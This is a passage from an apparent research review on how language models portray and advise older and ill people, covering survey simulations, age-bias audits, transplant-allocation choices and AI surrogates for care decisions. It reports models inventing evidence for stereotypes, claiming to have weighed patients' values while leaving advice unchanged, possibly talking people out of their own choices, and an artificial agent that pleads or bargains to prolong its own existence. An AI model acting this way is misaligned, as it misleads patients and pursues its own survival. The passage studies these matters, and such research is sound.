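Li and colleagues also point out that their two methods differ in the form of the answer as well as in perspective. Role-play required three answers from one person, while direct estimation required seven probabilities for a population. This difference could by itself produce some of the errors. For example, if 65% of older people answered "hardly ever" (scored 1) on each question, 30% "some of the time" (2) and 5% "often" (3), their average total over the three questions would be 4.2, about the same as in the survey. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 3, and one that always gave the middle answer would score 6.

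The role-play averages for older people were often close to these two numbers. DeepSeek's were between 3.4 and 3.7. Mistral's were between 6.0 and 6.3 in France, Italy and Poland, and Terra's were about 6.0 in Italy and Poland. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues do not report how much the individual answers varied. It fits the lack of variety that other researchers have found in simulated respondents, but it is incomplete. Mistral and Terra gave lower scores when they played younger people in the same countries, so the words "65 or older" also raised their scores.

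Researchers could test whether the answer format or the role-play causes the errors by changing one at a time. To change only the format, they could ask a model playing an older Italian how likely it would be to choose each option. To change only the role, they could ask the model to predict one older Italian's three answers without playing that person. If the errors disappeared in one of these tests, whatever that test changed would be the cause.

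When the woman asks about her operation, the chatbot's task is to advise her, not to pretend to be her or estimate percentages. It might draw on the kind of knowledge Terra showed in its direct estimates or on the stereotype it showed in the role, and a survey experiment can't determine which.

### Studies in which models matched older people

Some results look much better for the models. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), simulated older people made almost the same choices as 20 real adults aged 60 or over. Both groups decided whether they would take part in eight scenarios, which varied in whether people had many social ties, trusted one another and could expect favours in return. Across the scenarios, the shares of real and simulated people willing to take part had a correlation of 0.974.

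That number is based on only eight points, and the scenarios ranged from very favourable to very unfavourable. A rule that counted the favourable conditions would probably correlate strongly with people's choices too. The simulated people also reacted more extremely than the real ones. When trust improved, 33% of the poorer real participants changed their minds and agreed, compared with 17% of the poorer simulated ones. Among the better-off, the shares were 67% and 83%. Ling and colleagues did not include a younger group, so they could not test whether the model captured what distinguishes older people. The model also had a detailed profile of each simulated person, including health, income and education.

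*SocioBench* (2025) provides broader evidence to the contrary. It compares seven models' simulated answers to sociological surveys with real answers from several age bands, and accuracy seems to differ little between the bands. On questions about citizenship, for instance, GPT-4o was right about 44% of the time for people aged 18 to 25, and within about a percentage point of that for those aged 56 to 65. If models knew much less about older people, their accuracy should fall with age. But people in their early sixties are still fairly close to middle age, and a model can score equally well on two groups by giving the most common answer for both.

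*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 500 simulated patients, created from detailed profiles, with 400 real people on how much they distrust the health care system. The paper reports that the simulation reproduced the human pattern by age. However, neither the simulated patients nor the real people differed significantly by age, so a simulation whose answers didn't depend on age would have matched the pattern as well. The simulated patients were also much more likely than the real people to say that they received good care.

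### Who writes and who rates

Two common explanations for why models' answers lean towards those of young people are that young people write more of the text online and do more of the rating. Direct figures for either are hard to find, because few documents give their authors' ages and counting raters by age would require each developer's records of who compared the answers.

Related studies show that older people can easily be underrepresented when researchers collect ratings. Of the 822 people who rated the photographs that Ridoy and colleagues used, 41 (5%) were 60 or over. A second collection of photographs in their study had 204 raters with an average age of 23.9. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) asked people to compare marketing ideas from different models, much as raters do in preference training. People aged 25 to 54 made about 9,600 comparisons, while people aged 65 to 74 made 97. None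 of these groups trained a chatbot, so the figures only make it plausible that the people who do are also mostly young.

Even a severe shortage of older raters may not shift the average very much. As a rough guide:

shift = (older people's share of the population − their share of raters) × difference between older people and everyone else

If people over 60 make up a quarter of adults but 5% of raters, and they differ from everyone else by 0.58 standard deviations, the average shifts by 0.20 × 0.58, or about 0.12 standard deviations. The 0.58 is a generous assumption, because it was the gap in risk taking between 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds in the Global Preference Survey. The typical error in GPT-5.4's simulation of Singaporeans was more than three times the 0.12 shift. The same arithmetic applies to a shortage of older writers.

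Preference training could enlarge the shift, since it can turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly unanimous answer. This would fit the finding that models' values lie at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Zhang and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning and found that it always changed their values, bringing the Qwen model's closer to people's and moving those of early Llama models further away. A company's choice of training data and methods may therefore matter as much as the age of its raters. Repeating that comparison with separate age groups would show whether models' values are already closer to those of young people after pretraining.

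A shortage of older writers and raters also doesn't easily explain the mistakes models make when they play older people. Mistral and Terra made them too lonely, and the picture models made them too nostalgic and too fragile, whereas a model that had read too little by old people would probably make them too similar to everyone else. These errors are more likely to come from what other people have written about the old, such as charity appeals, novels with a sad grandparent, and articles about an epidemic of loneliness. Li and colleagues and Ridoy and colleagues both note that the errors fit common stereotypes, but neither group could establish where they come from. If they do come from what others have written, adding more text about old age could make the portrayals worse unless old people had written it.

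## Audits of model judgments about old and sick people

A model that exaggerates loneliness when it role-plays an older Italian does little harm unless similar assumptions affect what it tells real people or which of two patients it would treat first. Researchers check for such effects with audits, asking a model many similar questions to see how age or illness affects its answers.

An audit can show that a model lacks a value that old or sick people have, that it applies a stereotype to someone it has no information about, or that it favors one side of a moral question on which people disagree. Training on more writing by old people could supply a missing value and might weaken a stereotype, but it wouldn't settle a moral disagreement.

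### What models assume about older people

*Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 824 short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer a question. In one, a 29-year-old man talks to an 84-year-old friend about how much politics has changed, and the question is which of them is resistant to change. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but GPT-3.5 picked the 84-year-old. Its answers contained an assumption about age in 411 of the scenes, about half.

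| Subject | Answers with an assumption about age | Negative about older people | Negative about younger people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 175 | 105 | 0 |
| Memory and physical decline | 104 | 61 | 8 |
| Resistance to change | 73 | 41 | 0 |
| Work | 56 | 0 | not reported |

Some of these assumptions are true on average. A 70-year-old at a concert is more likely to have poor hearing than her granddaughter, so GPT-3.5's answer would have been sensible if it had been forced to guess. But it was free to say that it couldn't tell, and it sometimes invented evidence instead. Asked whether a pensioner or a high-school pupil was more up to date, it described an interview in which the pensioner felt overwhelmed and relied on grandchildren for help. This looks like a stereotype learned from text. We can learn little from it about whether the model lacks human values, because most of the questions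 were about what people can do, not what they want.

Later models tend to be more flattering. In *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model* (2025), Hong and Choi had GPT-4o write 100 descriptions of a person's personality for each age from 10 to 90, in ten-year steps. Another language model scored each sentence from −1 to 1 for warmth and for competence. Competence peaked at 0.40 for 30-year-olds and fell steadily from age 60. The descriptions of people aged 70, 80 and 90 were also much more alike than those of people aged 30, 40 and 50, although a person's health can change a great deal between 70 and 90.

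Hong and Choi repeated the exercise in November 2025 with GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model for *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes* (2026). Both models described people aged 60 and over as warmer and less competent than younger people, with fewer ambitions and goals.

It is unclear whether "fewer ambitions" is a mistake, because socioemotional selectivity theory predicts fewer long-term goals in people who see little time ahead. Hong and Choi compared the models' descriptions of different ages with one another, not with what old people report about themselves. The prompt gave only an age, so the models had to generalise. The description would do more harm if a model still applied it to an 84-year-old woman after she had said she was training for a choir tour.

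In preliminary tests with 100 runs per question, GPT-5-mini scored higher on hostile ageism when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English. The same was true of benevolent ageism, the assumption that old people are likeable but need help and protection. Yet the model's general attitudes towards old people were slightly more positive in Chinese. Because the answers changed with the language, they probably reflect attitudes in the text the model learned each language from, rather than a single fixed view of old age.

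Benevolent ageism is easy to miss in a single answer because it sounds kind. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 594 short stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 22 everyday subjects, such as making friends, online banking and debt, they requested stories for "an older adult", "a younger adult" and "a person". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then estimated each main character's age and recorded who helped whom.

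When the prompt gave no age, the median main character was 30. Only 15 of these 198 characters were 60 or over, and all 15 came from Gemini. In the stories for an older adult, someone younger helped the main character about 55% of the time, compared with 8% for someone of the same age. The help sometimes turned into control. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, a refrigerator locks a drawer for its owner's protection.

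Older characters still solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sojib and colleagues had no human-written stories for comparison, and people given the same instructions might write similar ones. The wording of the instructions may also have contributed to the results, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader.

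Sojib and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which models expressed less hostile ageism than people did but about as much benevolent ageism. That fits the difference between GPT-3.5's forgetful old men and GPT-5's well-meaning grandchildren, but the two audits used such different tests that comparing them can't establish a trend. For the 84-year-old woman with heart failure, benevolent ageism may be the bigger risk, because a chatbot that treats old people as needing protection could recommend the nursing home in a warm tone.

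### Choosing whom to save

In other audits, models have to choose between people's lives. Many of these use the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. People from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom it should spare. Researchers summarise the influence of age as a difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else that varied:

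age effect = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in 10,000 scenarios with the human results from that experiment. The models answered with no role and in 14 roles, such as a religious person, a man or an older person. Every human group favoured saving the young, including the older participants. Assigning a role tended to move GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 towards saving older people, but many different roles had this effect, so it doesn't show that the models understood how old people see the matter.

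The "older" role covered ages 32 to 75, so it is a poor guide to how a model would play someone aged 84. Most of the human participants who gave their age were under 30, which makes the Moral Machine a weak source on what old people think about being sacrificed.

Larger models make choices more like people's. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 models and model settings and measured how far each was from the human results on nine factors, including age, sex, social status and obeying the law:

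distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences)

A model ten times as large was typically about 21% closer to people's judgments, and models that reasoned before answering were closer too. After Takemoto controlled for size, a later release date made no difference, although nearly all the models came from 2024 and 2025. But the distance combines all nine factors, so a model that is off by 0.1 on every factor has the same distance, 0.3, as one that is off by 0.3 on age alone. Getting closer to people might also mean favouring the young more strongly, which some people would not consider an improvement.

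Kidney transplants are a more realistic case, because there are never enough kidneys. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) described patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). This gave eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The researchers compared the choices of 289 people with those of several models, each of which went through the pairs 30 times.

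People and most of the models favoured the younger patient when nothing else differed, but they differed in how much weight they gave to age. Most people would give a kidney to a heavy drinker of 30 before a light drinker of 70 in the same health. Many models chose the 70-year-old, and Llama 3.3 70B never chose a heavy drinker over a light one. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger was a heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

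The models' choices also varied much less than people's. In a related test with 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

Models seem able to learn these values from examples. Training the small model Qwen 3 14B on 3,960 choices by 132 people raised its accuracy in predicting further choices by the same people from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same choices reached 78%. The model needed only a few thousand examples of how people weigh age against drinking, and no experience of kidney failure. But Dickerson and colleagues did not separately analyze the choices made by old people or by patients waiting for a kidney, which would test whether experience matters.

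### What counts as age bias

Auditors who call a model's preference for the young a bias need to say what the model should do instead. Many people think a kidney should go to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old, because the 70-year-old has already had the chance to live through most stages of life. Ethicists call this the fair-innings argument. In some versions, the claim to treatment weakens with every year lived. In others, everyone has an equal claim up to some age, such as 70, and a weaker one after that. Egalitarians reply that age alone is no reason to treat anybody differently. Others care about how much good a treatment will do, and would use age only to estimate how long a patient will benefit.

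These positions are hard to tell apart in the kidney test, because someone who picks the 30-year-old may believe in fair innings or may expect the kidney to give more years of life. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, removed this ambiguity by telling GPT-5 that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model made 30,618 choices about who should get resources such as home monitoring, a quicker specialist appointment or money for rehabilitation equipment. The patients were 30, 60 or 90 and also differed in race, gender, appearance, job, connections, fame and donations to the hospital.

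GPT-5 treated patients aged 30 and 60 about equally, but a 90-year-old's odds of being chosen were only 0.23 times those of a 60-year-old. That ratio would normally mean that a patient with a 50% chance of being chosen over a 60-year-old would have a 19% chance if they were 90 instead of 60. The chance actually fell only to about 41%, because GPT-5 tended to choose whichever patient came first in the prompt, and averaging over both orders shrinks the effect of everything else.

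Whether GPT-5 was biased against the 90-year-old depends on the standard:

| Standard | What it requires | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the public | Favouring the young as much as people do | In the kidney test, DeepSeek favoured them more and Llama 3.3 less |
| Equal treatment | Ignoring age | GPT-5 failed at 90, and most models failed in the kidney test |
| Fair innings, with a claim that weakens every year | Favouring whoever has lived less | GPT-5 failed, because it treated 30 and 60 alike |
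| Fair innings, with a cut-off at about 70 | Equal claims before the cut-off and weaker ones after it | GPT-5 passed |
| Greatest benefit | Using age only as a clue to benefit | GPT-5 failed, because the benefit was equal; the kidney test can't tell |

The same choices are thus either discrimination or a respectable moral position. GPT-5 may have been applying the cut-off version of fair innings, or its choices may have come from a stereotype that associates the age of 90 with frailty, despite the statement that the benefit was equal. Gandhi and Balas recorded only choices and priority scores, so their results can't show which. Their main objection is that a hospital using the model would be applying a rule about age that nobody had stated or approved.

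Age was also far from the strongest influence. Describing a patient as Indigenous instead of white raised the chance of selection by 31 percentage points, and giving the patient a high-status job instead of hourly service work lowered it by almost 20. GPT-5 often favoured people from disadvantaged groups, but it didn't favour the very old. The test probably exaggerates all these effects, because it didn't let GPT-5 call a tie. It took place on a single day, 8 October 2025, so newer versions may choose differently.

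### Advice to one patient

The woman of 84 wants advice about her operation and isn't competing with anyone for it. Her age can legitimately affect the answer, because surgery is often riskier for old people. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) reports how often six models that accept speech recommended surgery. The rate differed significantly with the patient's age in four of the models when they answered directly, and in five when they reasoned step by step. One model recommended surgery for 73.5% of elderly patients, 11.8 percentage points less than for younger ones.

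The models' lower rate of recommending surgery for old people could reflect sound caution or a habit of undertreating them. But in two of the models the pattern reversed when they reasoned before answering, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent assessment of surgical risk. A lower rate may suit a patient who puts independence first, but only by coincidence.

A good adviser would respond to what a patient says she wants, and Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether models do. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gave advice on two cases based on real medical notes, one about a cancer patient having chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Basu added a statement such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or its opposite, or one of ten others about matters such as risk and cost. The model also rated how aggressive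 its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5. Basu then calculated how far the statement had moved the rating:

sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

Dividing by 4, the largest possible change, puts the result between 0 and 1. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. (Basu also describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the index values correspond to 13% to 27%.) Statements about quality and length of life had some of the largest effects, averaging 0.28.

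The models recommended more aggressive treatment for patients who put longevity first, and this effect easily passed the study's strict significance threshold of about p = 0.001. They recommended less aggressive treatment for patients who put quality of life first, but that effect fell just short of the threshold (p = 0.002). The models may add treatment more readily than they withhold it, or the scores may have had less room to fall. Claude and Gemini started at an average of 2, so they could drop by only one point, which would count as a sensitivity of 0.25 even if they followed the patient's preference completely.

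Every model's answer in every case included a statement that the patient's values had been acknowledged, even when the recommendation barely changed. The woman could read that a chatbot had considered her wish for independence and still get much the same advice as someone who wanted the opposite. Similar advice would sometimes be correct, because a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever he prefers. Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive in the heart case. Having it list the patient's values before answering slightly lowered its sensitivity. Having it score each treatment against those values moved the rating in the expected direction for five of eight statements instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

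The study is small, with two cases, each run once, and it relies on the models' own ratings. The models usually moved in the right direction but often not far, which suggests that the problem is more how they weigh relevant considerations than whether they recognize them. Basu did not vary the patient's age, so the study doesn't show whether the models give less weight to what old patients say.

### Doctors as a standard

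There is also some gap between what patients want and what doctors recommend. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 American physicians and 12 models to choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 difficult cases. In every case, one option served some values at the expense of others. The values were the four that medical ethics courses usually teach: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and being fair to everyone.

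To work out priorities from choices, the researchers gave each option +1 for a value it promoted, −1 for one it violated and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a weight w to each value, using the difference d between the two options' scores:

log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ w × d

Finally, they converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight of the models had priorities within the range of individual physicians, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large closest to the group. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6% to 13%.

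These percentages make the gap look larger than it would be in practice. When one option promotes autonomy but violates the patient's medical interest, and the other does the reverse, the fitted formula predicts that the physicians would choose autonomy in about 61% of cases and that a model giving autonomy 10% would choose it in about 36%. This assumes that the remaining percentages are split equally among the other three values. The difference is still large for a patient whose wishes conflict with standard treatment.

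The exact percentages also depend on who scored the options. When other physicians rescored them, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only half of the models, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. GPT-5.2 also gave the most aggressive advice in Basu's study when the patient stated no preference, so two quite different tests gave consistent results for that model.

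The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so the models could evidently identify autonomy as a consideration. The physicians disagreed about how much autonomy should count against a patient's medical interest. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Individual models nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, so asking the same chatbot twice will seldom give a patient the second opinion that another doctor might.

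Though consistent, the models did respond to changes in the values expressed in a case. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden statements, three leading models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when only the wording changed. But none of these studies gave a model two patients with the same illness and the same stated wish, one aged 44 and the other 84. That test would show whether a model that respects a younger patient's refusal of an operation argues against the same refusal from an older one.

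## Attempts to supply what text leaves out

If models misjudge old and sick people, researchers can try adding what the models seem to lack, such as a fuller account of someone's life, that person's own answers or a simulated body. If a model then predicts people better, it probably lacked the addition or something that came with it. But an addition can also help a model use something it had already learned.

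### Life stories written by a model

In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many simulated respondents fail because researchers use the wrong kind of model. Training as an assistant narrows the range of voices a pretrained model can write in, so a chatbot playing a pensioner still writes like a polite assistant.

Kang therefore goes back to pretrained models and gives them open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself." The model responds with the life story of an invented person. Kang estimates each invented author's traits and matches the authors to real survey participants. The strength of a match is the chance that the author shares all of the participant's traits:

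match = P(same age group) × P(same sex) × P(same education) × …

The model then answers survey questions as the author of the matched story. On Pew Research Center opinion surveys, this method matched the overall pattern of real Americans' answers more closely than earlier methods did, including for under-represented groups.

These stories contain no new testimony, because a model wrote them. If they improve its answers, much of the relevant information must already have been in the model, and a list of traits alone didn't bring it out. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Terra estimated older Italians' loneliness well but played an older Italian badly. Kang's method can therefore bring out more of what a model has learned about a group, but it can't supply anything that nobody has written down. An invented memoir by a woman of 84 may repeat what other people have written about women of that age.

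### A person's own answers

Interviews with people add information. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for roughly two hours each, then had a model use each transcript to answer the General Social Survey as that person. In the 2024 version of the study, these simulated people, or agents, matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 71% on the same measure.

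*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* tests a cheaper source of information, and does so with people over 50. The researchers took participants from France, Germany and Spain in a large European survey of ageing. They gave the model Qwen 3 14B either seven facts about a person or about 175 of that person's survey answers, and had it predict an answer they had withheld. For each question, they compared the agents with the real participants:

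distance = ½ × Σ |share of real people giving an answer − share of agents giving it|

The distance between the two patterns is the smallest share of the agents' answers that would have to change for the patterns to match. Over 15 questions, the average distance fell from 0.42 with the seven facts to 0.28 with the survey answers. For people's ratings of their own health, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13, but this task was easy because the researchers withheld only the target question and left in other answers about health.

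The extra answers did not bring the model's overall pattern of answers closer to the real one for recent sadness or life satisfaction, but they did help it predict individuals' answers to both questions. For life satisfaction, the correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.31 to 0.49. The model became better at telling contented people from discontented ones, but not at estimating how many there were of each.

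Another question was about people's sense of time, which is important in theories of ageing. Participants said which period mattered most to them when planning their saving and spending. "Next year" was their third most common answer, but the agents rarely chose it, even when given 175 answers, and chose "next few years" too often.

The researchers also tried to reproduce an older American finding about saving for retirement. Jacobs-Lawson and Hershey had surveyed 270 working adults and related their saving to three things: knowledge of retirement planning (K), future time perspective, meaning how far people think ahead (T), and willingness to take financial risks (R). Their final equation had this form:

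saving = b₁K + b₂T + b₃R + b₄KT + b₅KR + b₆TR + b₇KTR

The product terms represent interactions. For example, a positive b₆ means that the association between willingness to take risks and saving is more positive among people who think far ahead than among people who don't. For this test, the survey-based agents each had about 465 answers from participants in the General Social Survey. The table shows the main results, with "n.s." marking effects that were not statistically significant.

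| Effect on saving | Real people | Agents with seven facts | Agents with survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Time perspective | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Knowledge × time | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.09 |
| Time × risk | 0.13 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.09 |

Only the agents with survey answers showed a significant interaction among all three factors, which the researchers count as a success. But these agents reversed the interaction between time and risk, and showed an interaction between knowledge and time that real people had not. The agents with seven facts came closer to real people on the three simple effects. The original participants were aged 25 to 45, so this test does not measure how attitudes relate to one another in old age.

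### How much a long record helps

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a panel of Dutch households. They used people's answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's answers to later surveys. GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of answers exactly with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts. A summary of the person's earlier answers, plus the most relevant of those answers, raised this to 53.1%.

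Years of answers therefore added only about two percentage points to what the background facts provided, though the overall pattern of answers improved more clearly. In this test, the models were about as accurate for older people as for other age groups.

The agents' answers were closest to people's on family, politics and religion, and furthest on personality, social life and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that the harder subjects depend more on lived experience and on how people see themselves. That is possible, but a human stranger with plenty of lived experience would also struggle to guess whether a particular Dutch woman is shy. The models did worse where people's answers varied a lot, and this variation was the strongest predictor of their errors. The models may have understood what shyness is but lacked information about the individual.

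Agents can also give plausible answers to every question and still be unlike any real person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* tests for this by treating each person as a list of 100 answers. The researchers measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one, and took the distance that 95% of people fell within. They then divided it by the same measure among real people:

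coverage gap = distance to nearest simulated person / distance to nearest other real person

On the World Values Survey, where a second sample of real people would score about 1, six language models given demographic facts scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the real totals for that question scored 1.16, and a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. Both had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the people in the test. Still, no language model beat the statistical model, even when the researchers used stronger models or let each agent see all its own earlier answers.

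Interviews may not solve this problem. *Silicon Samples* notes that Park and colleagues acknowledge their agents could predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across a group.

Unusual combinations of views matter when someone asks for advice. A simulated group could contain the right number of people who would not trade a day of life for better health, and the right number who would refuse treatment to prolong life, but nobody who holds both views. An adviser that learned from such a group might treat a patient with both views as contradicting herself.

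### Simulated older people

Some researchers build simulated older people to train nurses or try out treatments. In *Elder-Sim*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted such characters to keep the same personality from one conversation to the next. They created three older characters and three health professionals, each with set scores on five personality traits. They ran each character five times through ten situations, including moving into assisted living and planning for the end of life.

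The researchers compared four versions of the system. The simplest had only a written description of the character. The others added, one after another, a memory of past events, a diagram linking the character's history to beliefs and reactions, and further training on 19,717 examples made from a Chinese survey of ageing. To measure whether a trait showed up consistently, they used Cronbach's alpha, which for k separate scores is:

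α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the scores / variance of their total)

Alpha is close to 1 when the scores rise and fall together. Average alpha was 0.70 for the simplest version, 0.71 with memory, 0.89 with the diagram and 0.94 after the further training. Repeated tests also gave more similar results, and the characters became easier to tell apart.

The formula compares a character's scores only with one another, so a caricature could do extremely well. One sample character is a 72-year-old widowed teacher who has traditional values and distrusts modern technology. If he complains about computers in all ten situations, he counts as consistent, whether or not real widowed teachers do the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their characters' behavior with that of real older people over time.

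A good simulation of an old person might also need to be less steady in some respects. Most of the frail people in the South London study changed their most important aim of care at least once in six months. Someone's personality can stay the same while their aims change, so a simulation would have to reproduce both the stable personality and the changing aims.

Elder-Sim therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more about what old people want. Its characters' consistency doesn't show that they hold values either, because the researchers specified the personalities and then measured how well the system kept to them. Memory helped only a little, which fits Zare's argument that stored records are not enough for a character unless they change how it evaluates new events.

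Training on survey data could still improve what a model knows about older people, if enough of them took part in the surveys. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* cites a study by Suh and colleagues in which training on large amounts of survey data reduced the gap between models' answers and people's by up to 46%.

Training on older people's ratings could change how a model weights their preferences in its default answers. To test this, researchers could have people under 40 and people over 75 rate the same pairs of answers, train one model on each set of ratings, and ask other people over 75 which model advises them better. If they preferred the model trained on the older group's ratings, a shortage of older raters would be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues' experiment with political and religious groups could serve as a template. Old people would need to write some of the answers,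 because raters can't choose a consideration that neither answer in a pair mentions.

### Asking the person

A simpler remedy is to ask people what they value. In advance care planning, people say what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tried out an AI system that might one day speak for a patient. Their 15 participants were aged 41 to 68, and most had personal or family experience of serious illness.

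Participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept in exchange for a longer life. They then read five situations, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart. After each decision, they saw what the system, which ran on GPT-4o, recommended for them and why, and they could correct it before the next situation.

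The researchers report that participants agreed with the system in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but participants gave that verdict after reading the system's reasons. The system's recommendation had matched the participant's own earlier decision in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases of agreement, the participant had first chosen the opposite.

Even 75% is only slightly better than the result of giving everyone the most popular answer to each situation, which the individual decisions show would have been right in 53 cases (71%). That rule depends on knowing people's answers beforehand, and with 15 people the difference means little either way. The study shows that people will tell such a system what they want and try to correct it, but it provides little evidence that the system learned what made each person different.

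In the nine changes of mind, the system may have reminded people of something they cared about, as a good doctor might, or talked them into its own view. An adviser can learn more about a patient's values by asking questions, and it gives those values more weight if it acts on the answers. But if it also changes the answers, agreement no longer measures its accuracy. Researchers could separate these effects by asking people again a week later, without showing them the system's reasons.

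Participants disagreed about how much power the system should have. Some wanted it only to help them work out their wishes or understand difficult situations. Others imagined it defending their wishes against relatives, or making decisions that a person would have to approve.

A system that defends someone's wishes needs a way to check whether those wishes are still current. During a single session, nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference they had entered. Sim and colleagues note that care plans often become fixed documents, partly because hospitals have trouble sharing them and many people don't know they can update them. A chatbot could ask again after every hospital stay and record the date and the person's state of health with each answer. A doctor could then see that the person had said "no more operations" during a week of poor health in March.

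### When an earlier wish conflicts with a later one

If the 84-year-old woman changes her mind while she can still understand the decision, her doctors should follow her new wish. It is much harder to know what to do if she develops dementia. Suppose she wrote at 84 that she wanted no life-prolonging treatment once she could no longer recognise her children. At 88 she doesn't recognise them, but she enjoys the garden and sings along to the radio. Then she gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

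In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following the earlier wish. He separates people's interest in pleasant experiences from their critical interests, which concern what makes their life good as a whole. The woman could judge her whole life when she was 84, and she decided that she did not want it to end this way. At 88 she can enjoy an afternoon but can no longer make such a judgment. She also wrote the document for the time when she couldn't decide. If doctors set it aside because she now seems content, she never had the control over her future that it was meant to give her.

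The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them. The woman at 88 may no longer care about the plans she made at 84, and she is the one who will die without the antibiotics. Dresser also doubts that people know enough about dementia when they write such documents. This objection resembles Paul's argument about parenthood, because the woman had to judge a life she had never lived. Healthy people often underestimate how well they would adapt to illness, and she may have made the same mistake.

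Dworkin's argument requires a well-informed, settled wish, but many people sign these documents after a short conversation. Dresser's argument is strongest when the patient clearly enjoys her life, and applies less to a patient who is frightened and in pain. A specific instruction that the woman repeated for years, after caring for a husband with dementia, should therefore count for more than a box she ticked once, though many people would still find it hard to let her die while she was singing.

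An AI surrogate trained on her writing would probably favour the earlier wish, whatever its designers thought about this dispute. She may have left thousands of messages from before her illness and almost none from after it began. The system would have detailed information about her reasons at 84, but it would have information about the singing only if a nurse provided it. It could produce fluent arguments, in her own style, for something she no longer seems to want. More of her old writing would make this imbalance worse. A surrogate would need recent observations from the people who look after her, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give them against her own words.

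### A simulated body that wears out

None of these remedies gives the model anything of its own to lose. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simple artificial agent whose words affect how long it survives. The agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall, and stops permanently at zero. In each encounter, a partner makes a request. The agent can answer and plead for protection, answer and offer an exchange, refuse but still plead, or refuse in silence. The partner may then protect it from losing health in that round.

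The agent chooses by estimating how much life each action would leave it:

value of an action = Σ P(partner's response) × expected remaining life after that response

At full health, an agent loses about 4 points in a round without protection and another 1.75 if it gives an answer. Answering is therefore better than silence only if it brings protection more than about 44% of the time (1.75 / 4). The agent learns from experience how likely an answer is to bring protection. In one simulated world, partners tended to reward pleading after a polite request and an offer of exchange after a businesslike one. In another, partners did the reverse, and agents in that world learned the opposite habits.

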